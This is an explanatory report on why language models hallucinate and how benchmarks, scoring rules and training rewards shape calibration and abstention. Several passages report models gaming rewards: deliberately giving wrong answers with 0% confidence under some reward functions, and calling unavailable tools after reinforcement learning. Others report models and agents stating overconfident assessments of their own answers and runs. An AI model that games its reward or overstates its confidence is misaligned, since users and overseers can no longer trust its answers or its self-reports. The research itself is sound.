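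Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucinations, or plausible false statements, persist through the later stages of training. Errors first arise in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate text and becomes roughly calibrated in doing so. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Developers then try to remove these errors, but they choose between models and training methods using benchmarks that reward guessing. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give it less credit than a fair answer containing factual errors.

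*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Correct minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Correct when told to make a best guess | 21.8% | 20.2% |

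o4-mini looks better on hit rate alone, but it makes almost four times as many errors as the other model. Its lead disappears when both models are told that wrong guesses are not penalized.

### Stating the threshold, and the objections

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt. For example, the prompt might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because mistakes lose 3 points. They want established benchmarks to adopt such rules, since a separate hallucination test would be outweighed by the many benchmarks that reward guessing. Stating the threshold also means that one model can be best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers, whereas with a hidden threshold, a model that answers more often may be best for some users and one that declines more often may be best for others.

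The 2026 paper tested whether this would encourage developers to adopt a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the answers disagree. The researchers tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With ordinary grading, the remedy lowered every model's hit rate (from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro), so a developer watching that number would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised every model's score.

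A 1-point penalty also favoured the remedy for all four models when the prompt didn't state the rule, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the incentive. Stating the rule had a separate benefit, raising Grok 4's average score without the remedy from 0.02 to 0.22 under the same penalty.

Kalai and colleagues accept that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one is less like everyday use. Without one, evaluators would have to decide how harmful each error would be. A made-up meaning for an acronym, for example, does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator, but evaluators would often disagree about such judgments. Stating the threshold avoids this dispute but doesn't test whether a model can judge the stakes itself.

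Another objection is that the three categories of correct, wrong and abstained are too crude. They treat small and large errors alike, and none of them fits a hedged answer, a clarifying question or a reply such as "sometime in autumn". The 2025 paper concedes this but argues that three categories are still better than two. It also argues that web search will not solve the problem, because the grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails.

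It is harder to show that benchmarks are responsible for the hallucinations that remain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the argument, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause them. The proof shows that an incentive exists, but not how strongly developers respond to it. Ravikumar's *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites work by Yin and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which rewards correct answers, made models more likely to call tools that weren't available. This supports the view that models learn to do whatever earns a high score, but it concerns training rewards rather than leaderboards.

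Ravikumar calls benchmark reform necessary but not sufficient, and acknowledges that training for honesty has already narrowed the gap. That progress came while the main benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining, which weakens the claim that reform is necessary. Ravikumar's practical proposals, which don't depend on that claim, are that evaluators report correct, wrong and abstained answers separately, break the results down by model capability, and publish calibration measures beside them.

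Calibration measures alone aren't enough to score a model fairly. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model has no calibration error if it answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time.

### Hit rate and restraint on AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a benchmark called *AA-Omniscience* that penalizes wrong answers (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models answer without search or other tools. The prompt tells them that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

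Another language model sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in these four groups, then

hit rate = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

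net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

The net score runs from −100 to 100. Its penalty of 1 point corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, but the prompt doesn't state the threshold. A model that takes "confident" to mean 90% sure will lose points by declining questions it would probably have answered correctly.

The first results, from November 2025, showed that knowing answers and abstaining when unsure are separate abilities. GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the most questions correctly, 39% each, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly but had the best net score, 4.8, because it made fewer errors. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was only 26%. Only three of the 36 models had positive net scores, so a model that always abstained would have ranked fourth with a score of zero.

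Scores have risen a lot since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in December 2026 with 79% correct and a net score of 67. It therefore got about 12% of the questions wrong. Since 21% of its replies were not correct, its hallucination rate was about 12/21, or 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

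The hallucination rate can be misleading because its denominator shrinks as a model learns more. If a model learns the answers to 50 questions it used to decline and changes in no other way, its hallucination rate rises even though it gives no more wrong answers than before.

| Per 100 questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 70 |
| Wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Declined | 60 | 10 |
| Hallucination rate | 25% | 67% |
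| Selective risk | 50% | 22% |
| Net score | 0 | 50 |

The model's hallucination rate has almost tripled, even though it makes as many errors as before and a user can trust its answers more. The rate also can't be used to tell restraint from ignorance. A model that always abstains has a perfect rate of 0%, and the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

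The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is a fairer basis for comparison. For Claude Fable 5.2 it is about 12%. For Gemini 4 Carbon it is at most about 4%, because its hallucination rate is 4% and the denominator of that rate can't be larger than the whole test. Carbon makes fewer errors, but the difference is much smaller than the hallucination rates of 57% and 4% suggest. Carbon also answers fewer questions correctly. Its net score is at most 64, the score of the third-placed entry, so its hit rate is at most about 66%.

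The better choice depends on how much the user loses from each error. With 79% correct and 12% wrong, Claude Fable 5.2 scores below zero if an error loses more than about 6.6 times what a correct answer gains. Someone with that much at stake would do better with a model that never answers, unless Claude Fable 5.2 declined more questions when told the stakes.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

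The four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 experiment abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by always abstaining.

Moon examined whether more abstention means a model is following the rule. The main experiment used 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. With the threshold at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires abstention to rise with the threshold.

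Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at one threshold should decline it at every higher one. Models broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and some broke it on up to 40%.

These failures might only mean that the models couldn't estimate their chance of being right. Moon therefore showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked it to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average response was 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, reached 0.46 and 0.31, but their decisions about ordinary questions still hardly changed with the threshold. The results may not apply to frontier models, which responded more in Kalai and colleagues' test, but they show that a high abstention rate can be a response to the prompt's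 wording.

An evaluator can also check whether a model abstains on the right questions. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, let a model answer or abstain, then made it give a best guess for every question it had declined. This shows how many errors it withheld and how many correct answers it withheld along with them. They measure the quality of abstention as

share of errors withheld + share of correct answers given − 1.

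A model that always abstains scores 0 because it withholds all its errors but gives none of its correct answers. A model that always answers also scores 0, and a model that withholds all its errors and none of its correct answers scores 1.

In their own prompt, they ask the model for its confidence, urge it to be truthful, and tell it that it will score 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or when p is above 0.7. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA.

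| Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors withheld | Correct answers given | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% | 0.35 |
| I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% | 0.44 |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% | 0.48 |
| Always abstain | 0% | undefined | 100% | 0% | 0 |

With the plain instruction, the model had the lowest risk but withheld more than half of the correct answers. The same instruction made another model, Llama-3-8B, decline 99.8% of the questions. For GPT-5 mini, a cut-off on stated confidence worked slightly better than the I-CALM prompt at the same coverage. Averaged over three models, the I-CALM prompt had 28.7% higher abstention quality than the best alternative at the same coverage.

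### Learning when to abstain

If prompts don't make a model follow a confidence threshold, developers can train it to do so or apply the threshold outside the model. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to answer or abstain correctly at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but this rose to more than 90% when Moon added the line "Keep your reply to a few words". A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but adding the same line again stopped it from abstaining.

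Terven and colleagues compared both approaches on Qwen3-14B. For the first, they used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. For the second, they left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate copy, the selector, on 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions to predict whether an answer was correct. The system showed an answer only if the selector's recalibrated probability exceeded the threshold. As a baseline, they did the same with the original model's predictions of whether its own answers were correct.

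They tested everything at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which they had not used in the reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over the two thresholds for new TriviaQA questions and for a second dataset, NQ-Open. Scores use the third scale above.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA risk | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open risk | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
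| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Original model's own judgement, recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0 |

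On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions with fewer errors because it ranked answers better. The probability that a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one rose from 0.78 to 0.85. Recalibrating the original model's judgement with the selector's 8,000 training labels gave no such gain, because recalibration didn't change which answers ranked highest.

The reinforcement-learning results were inconclusive because the differences between versions changed direction from one training run to another. Terven and colleagues explain that their method may make the threshold t hard to learn. It samples several replies to a question and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. If all the replies are answers, raising t lowers every reward by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change. The model can therefore learn about the threshold only from questions it sometimes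 answers and sometimes abstains from.

Grading errors also affect these figures. Terven and colleagues marked answers by exact matching against a list. They reviewed 150 replies and judged that 40 of them were correct even though the matching had marked them wrong. They sampled the replies in groups based on the automatic mark and the filters' decisions, so the count doesn't give the overall rate of grading errors. But they confirmed every reply in the sample that the matching had marked correct, so the true risks are probably lower than the table shows. Correcting the wrong marks left the selector's advantage on TriviaQA almost unchanged.

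No method beat constant abstention on NQ-Open, because too few of the answers were correct to meet the thresholds. The researchers had done all the training and recalibration on TriviaQA. Moon found a similar problem with an external threshold on a model's recalibrated judgement of its own answers. When recalibrated on the same kind of questions as the test, the model scored above constant abstention at a threshold of 0.75. When recalibrated on TriviaQA, it answered 29% of PopQA questions at that threshold and scored below constant abstention. When recalibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, it was too cautious, but at a threshold of 0.5 it still did better than the prompt with the "I abstain" line. An external threshold ensures that the model never answers more questions as the stakes rise, but its answers are reliable enough only if the recalibration still holds for the questions users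 ask.

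## Measuring language models and agents

Using a confidence threshold requires a confidence score. A classifier outputs a probability for every class, but a language model outputs text, and evaluators can get a probability from it in several ways. The same model can look well calibrated by one method and badly overconfident by another.

### Whose confidence to measure

An evaluator first has to decide whether to measure the confidence of the model that wrote the answer or that of a second predictor that judges the answer, like the learned selector in the previous section. A good second predictor can make a product reliable even if the answering model is overconfident, so the evaluator should attribute that reliability to the two together.

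There are three common ways to get a confidence estimate from the model that gave the answer. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each possible next token a probability.

| Signal | How to obtain it | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens | How likely the model was to write exactly these words | Depends on wording and length |
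| Stated percentage | Ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct | Whether the answer is correct | Usually too high |
| Agreement | Ask the same question many times and count matching answers | How likely the model is to repeat the answer | A repeated mistake looks certain |

An answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a total probability of only 0.60. Evaluators often correct for length by averaging across tokens. They also have to decide whether "Paris" and "the city of Paris" count as one answer, since the model splits its probability between them.

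Token probabilities are much less useful as a measure of correctness when the model reasons in writing before it answers. The answer then mostly repeats a conclusion the model has already written, so the model assigns its tokens probabilities close to 1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* on a reasoning model that answered 63% of questions correctly. The average probability of its answer tokens had an ECE, or average gap between confidence and accuracy, of 0.36. However, correct answers had a higher average than wrong ones 72% of the time, the best discrimination of any method they tried, so recalibration could make this signal useful.

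Checking whether repeated answers agree would have caught the birthday error in the previous section, where a model gave three different dates in three attempts, but it would miss a wrong date that the model gives every time. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, add that sampling many answers takes a lot of computation and that the estimates can change with the prompts.

Stated percentages are the easiest of the three signals to collect and the only one users normally see. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note that users and other software usually receive only the model's text. They conclude that evaluators should specify which signal they tested, because a model's token probabilities can be calibrated while the confidence it states in text is not, or the reverse.

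The right confidence also depends on when the model is asked for it. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before it starts reasoning, which should equal its chance of solving the problem, from its confidence in a particular answer afterwards. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, its confidence beforehand should be 0.6. Afterwards, a model that can check its work should have confidence close to 1 on the six correct attempts and close to 0 on the other four. Both sets of forecasts are calibrated, but the Brier score is 0.24 for the first and near zero for the second.

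### Why pretraining tends to produce calibration

Developers pretrain a language model by minimizing its log loss on a huge collection of text. Log loss is a strictly proper score, so the best possible model would assign the text its true probabilities. No real model achieves this, but Kalai and colleagues show that a weak form of calibration requires much less.

They divide all plausible strings of text into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. Let p be the distribution of the training text and p̂ the model's distribution. Let A be the set of strings to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Their measure of miscalibration is

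δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

This is the gap between how often the model writes a string from A and how often a string from A appears in the training text. Measuring it is like checking a weather forecaster only on days when the forecast is above some threshold.

To see why training keeps δ small, suppose a developer multiplies the model's probability for every string in A by a number s, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The log loss becomes

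loss(s) = constant − p(A) ln s + ln(s × p̂(A) + 1 − p̂(A))

and its slope at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A). The size of that slope is δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, so the model hasn't reached a minimum.

For example, suppose strings from A make up 70% of the training text, but the model writes them only 60% of the time. Then δ is 0.1, and multiplying the probabilities of those strings by about 1.56 and renormalizing would raise the model's share to 70% and lower the log loss by 0.022. Training should find an improvement this simple if the model is flexible enough to make it.

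The argument covers only one threshold, so a small δ is weaker evidence of calibration than a small ECE. A small δ also requires no knowledge, since a model that gives every string the same probability has a δ of zero. No string exceeds the threshold, so A is empty.

### A lower bound on errors

Kalai and colleagues then show that a model with a small δ must make errors wherever valid statements are hard to tell from false ones. They turn the model into a classifier that labels a string valid if it belongs to A. They test it on a mixture in which half the strings are valid ones drawn from p and half are errors picked uniformly from E. If m is the share of strings that it labels wrongly, then

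**the model's error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ**

The error rate is the probability that the model writes a string from E. The bound has a short proof:

1. The classifier makes two kinds of mistakes, so 2m is the share of valid text outside A plus the share of all errors inside A.
2. The model gives each error inside A a probability above 1/|E|. The share of errors inside A is therefore no larger than the model's probability of writing one of them.
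3. The share of valid text outside A is at most δ more than the model's probability of writing something outside A.
4. Whatever the model writes outside A is either an error or a valid string. Each valid string there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they add at most |V|/|E|.
5. Adding these up shows that 2m is at most the error rate plus |V|/|E| plus δ.

A person's birthday may be missing from a model's training data even though ordinary text would give the correct date. A model asked for that birthday has two valid replies, the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 possible wrong dates.

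| Model | 2m | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of 365 dates at random | 1 | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always replies "I don't know" | 1 | 1 | None | 0% |
| Always gives the same wrong date | 1.003 | 1 | None | 100% |
| Somehow knows the right date | 0 | 0 | None | 0% |

The first model is perfectly calibrated because it gives each date a probability of 1/365, and each date is right with that probability. But almost everything it writes about the birthday is false, and the reader sees a single date stated as fact, without its probability.

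For facts that follow no pattern, the bound depends on the share that appear only once in the training data, as in the earlier birthday estimate. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. It builds on an estimator by Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen exactly once to estimate how much a sample had missed. With N training examples, the error rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

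singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a learning method whose model has a δ of zero and an error rate close to the singleton rate. With 100 million examples about birthdays and a singleton rate of 20%, a calibrated model's error rate is at least about 18.0%, and their method's is at most about 20.1%. A calibrated model can therefore make false statements at a substantial rate, and it must do so when it has too little data. They contrast facts that appear only once in the data with regularities like grammar, which recur often enough for a model to learn them.

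A finished product can still avoid false statements. For example, a question-and-answer database with a calculator would make no errors if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Its δ would be large, because that reply is rare in ordinary text. δ measures how closely a model imitates text, so a model can have a large δ and still give users confidence percentages that match how often it is right.

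### What later training does

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but much less so after post-training with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs.

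Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether the training or the chat format causes this. They compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, using the token probabilities of the answer letters. The table gives averages calculated from their results.

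| Version | Hit rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 68% | 0.06 |
| Post-trained, without the chat format | 72% | 0.19 |
| Post-trained, with the chat format | 73% | 0.22 |

Post-training caused most of the increase in ECE, and the chat format added a little. The worst case was the smaller Gemma 3 model, whose ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42. It answered 42% of the questions wrongly, so its ECE would have been about the same if it had been certain of every answer.

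The researchers then showed the models the four options one at a time and asked how likely each was to be correct. In one method they used the probability of the token "true", and in the others they asked for a percentage or a phrase such as "somewhat high".

| Way of asking | Average ECE, pretrained | Average ECE, post-trained in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token "true" | 0.10 | 0.29 |
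| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Verbal phrase | 0.34 | 0.50 |

These figures aren't comparable with the first table, because three of every four options shown were wrong. Within this test, stated confidence was much worse calibrated than the probability of "true" at both stages. Earlier work by Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than token probabilities for post-trained models, so an evaluator shouldn't assume either is better for a new model.

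The models were also more confident in an answer when the conversation showed it as their own. When the same answer appeared in the user's message, average confidence fell by 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases. ECE fell by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26, respectively. The drop in confidence was as large as 46 points for one Qwen3 model, but only 2 or 3 points for the larger Llama 3.1 model when asked for percentages or phrases.

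This suggests that presenting the model's answer as if the user had proposed it, then asking for a confidence, could improve calibration without any training. But confidence fell for right and wrong answers alike, so better calibration wouldn't show that the model is better at telling them apart.

### Three kinds of post-training compared

"Post-training" covers several methods, and they affect confidence differently. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in three ways on the same mathematics problems:

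- In supervised tuning, it imitated a larger model's written solutions that had reached the right answer.
- In reinforcement learning, it earned rewards for right final answers.
- In on-policy distillation, it wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each token.

The study measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were. It concerns discrimination, although it uses the word "calibration", because this measure isn't a probability of being correct. The first column of results shows how often the model, before reasoning, was more confident on a problem it could solve than on one it couldn't. The other columns show hit rates from voting among many solutions the model wrote, using either all of them or only the most confident 10%.

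| Version | Solvable problem ranked higher | Vote among all | Vote among most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59% | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised tuning | 53% | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 32% | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 64% | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before reasoning tended to be lower for problems it could solve than for those it couldn't. On the largest of the four test sets, with 500 problems, it was more confident about the solvable problem in a pair only 25.5% of the time. Reversing the ranking would identify the solvable problem 74.5% of the time, slightly better than the distilled model's 73.4%, so the confidence still contained information about which problems were solvable. Once the solutions were complete, the same model's confidence was the most useful of all for choosing among them.

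The supervised model's confidence was most useful partway through a solution. Li and colleagues abandoned uncertain solutions early, which cut the number of tokens by 70% and raised the hit rate on one competition from 18.8% to 26.9%. The distilled model's confidence was informative early in a solution but could later be higher for wrong solutions than for right ones. Averaging it over the whole text would mix the useful and misleading parts. Three of the four test sets contain only a few dozen problems each, so small differences between the averages mean little.

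### Rewards that make honest confidence optimal

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so stated confidence has no effect. Damani and colleagues added a Brier term. The model reasons, answers, states a confidence q, and receives

reward = Y − (q − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

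p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q = p, so for any answer, a model's expected score is highest when it states the actual chance that the answer is correct. That score is p², which grows with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be correct. For example, a model with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.64 on average if it states 80% and 0.60 if it states 100%. Switching to an answer with a 30% chance would score at most 0.09 on average.

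Many other rewards lack the second property, because a model can sometimes earn more by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models learn to do this. The table shows hit rates for a 3-billion-parameter model on questions where the researchers had removed some source passages.

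| Reward | Expected reward when honest | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | p | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Brier term only | −p(1 − p) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and Brier term | p² | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier term | p(2p − 1) | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness and log score | p − entropy | 20% | 6% | 2% |

A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. If the Brier term has a weight of 2, this is more than an honest attempt earns on average when its chance of being correct is below 0.5. With the log score, the threshold is about 0.65. Hard questions fall below these thresholds most often, and their hit rates fell by the largest proportion. Tan and colleagues prove that the Brier term is safe only with a weight of 1 or less. A weight of 2 barely affected hit rates on one set of mathematics problems but reduced them to almost zero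 on another.

Some of the affected models replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence. To a user, this is an abstention. A limit of 0.5 is equivalent to the threshold rule with a 1-point penalty. A developer might want that behaviour, but rewarding abstention explicitly is better than teaching models to give wrong answers on purpose.

Developers can also choose a reward that penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. In one of Tan and colleagues' examples, a model that states confidence q gets a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The expected reward is still highest when q equals p, the model's actual probability of being right. But when p is 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.130, while stating 0.5 lowers it by only 0.047. Models trained with such rewards tended to be less confident relative to their accuracy than models trained with rewards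 that penalize underconfidence more.

### Gains, losses and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several passages, after removing some of the passages. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar datasets.

| Method | Hit rate | ECE | Brier score | Hit rate, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
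| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate classifier's confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness had an ECE and a Brier score that both equaled its error rate, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. It would have had the same results by stating 100% confidence every time. Adding the Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and lowered the hit rate by less than a percentage point.

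Discrimination improved less than one would expect from the ECE. A model whose confidence was always 62.1%, its hit rate, would have a Brier score of 0.235, compared with 0.21 for the trained model. Most of the gain therefore came from lowering overall confidence to the hit rate.

On the unfamiliar datasets, confidence and accuracy still differed by an average of 21 percentage points. Lee and Lee found the same pattern in models they trained on mathematics, with larger losses for one model. Their own method, RL-ARC, also has the model report how confident it is in its reasoning.

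| Model and reward | Hit rate, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Hit rate, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with Brier term | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Llama-8B, correctness | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| Llama-8B, with Brier term | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
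| Llama-8B, RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

RL-ARC starts from the Brier reward and subtracts two penalties. When the answer is right, the model loses reward if its confidence in the reasoning differs from its confidence in the answer. When the answer is wrong, it loses reward for having been confident in the reasoning. Because of this second penalty, the model can expect more reward if it understates both confidences. If the two penalties had the same weight as the Brier term, a model would maximise its expected reward by stating 69% confidence in an answer that had an 80% chance of being right. Part of RL-ARC's advantage may therefore come from a bias towards low confidence, which helps when models are overconfident but would hurt a model that already understates its confidence.

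Finlay and colleagues rewarded a model separately for its confidence before and after reasoning. They scored the confidence before reasoning against the share of several attempts that succeed, and the confidence afterwards against the result of the single attempt. For the confidence before reasoning, either target makes the same number optimal, but the share is much less noisy. For the confidence afterwards, the share would be the wrong target because it doesn't depend on what the model has just written. On mathematics problems, their 7-billion-parameter model had an expected calibration error (ECE) 52.5% lower than the best method with one confidence, and its hit rate was within 2.1 percentage points of the best.

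All these rewards depend on the grader. If a grader rejects some right answers, a model gets the most reward by reporting as its confidence the probability that the grader will accept the answer, which is lower than the probability that the answer is right.

### Confidence in AI agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or changing a booking. Unlike a chatbot, an agent may act on a doubtful answer before the user can check it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web research and working with files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which the agent handles customer service for an airline.

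Each agent attempted every task five times. After each run, the researchers asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, with the full record of the run in view. They chose this method because companies often don't give customers access to token probabilities. If an agent's reply contained no usable number, the researchers estimated one from the errors during the run, so a few of the ratings may not be the agent's own. The agents were judging work presented as their own, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were most confident in that condition.

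Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did best. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 was notably well calibrated, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident. On τ-bench, all the agents were still severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models improved somewhat.

On GAIA, discrimination did not improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the newest models. The models had become better at estimating their overall success rate, but no better at recognizing which runs had failed. On τ-bench, discrimination generally improved in recent models, but for all except Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, keeping only the most confident runs worked no better than keeping runs at random.

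The τ-bench results are imprecise because they come from so few tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on 13 of 26 tasks and its confidence is unrelated to whether it succeeds. If we pair each success with each failure, the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident on the success will average 50%, with a 95% range from about 27% to 73%. Running each task five times narrows this range less than using five times as many tasks would, because an agent tends to succeed or fail on the same tasks each time. With GAIA's 165 tasks, the range is roughly 41% to 59%.

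Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" in the wider sense from the first section. Their overall score averages consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, and predictability, which is 1 minus the Brier score. They report safety separately. Their main conclusion is that this combined score has improved only a little in 24 months, while hit rates have risen steadily. Predictability also depends on the hit rate. An agent that always gives its overall hit rate as its confidence scores 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time, though in both cases its confidence doesn't help distinguish successes from failures.

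### Why a constant confidence looks calibrated

An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and states 70% confidence every time has an ECE of zero, like forecaster A. Rabanser and colleagues compare such an agent, which reviews code, with one that states 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. The table shows both agents' scores if each is right 70% of the time.

| Agent | ECE | Right run ranked above wrong run | Brier score |
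|---|---|---|---|
| Always states 70% | 0 | 50% (chance) | 0.21 |
| States 95% when right, 30% when wrong | 0.125 | 100% | 0.029 |

The second agent has the worse ECE but is far more useful, because its owner can accept every run with a stated confidence of 95% and send the others to a person. The first agent's owner has to check every run or none. An evaluator who reported only ECE would recommend the first agent, and one who reported only discrimination wouldn't notice that the second agent's runs with a stated confidence of 30% never succeed.

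### When the answer key is wrong

τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but Cuadron and colleagues found that 24 of them contained errors, such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26 for their main results. When they compared these with the full set, predictability improved for almost every agent, and calibration improved most.

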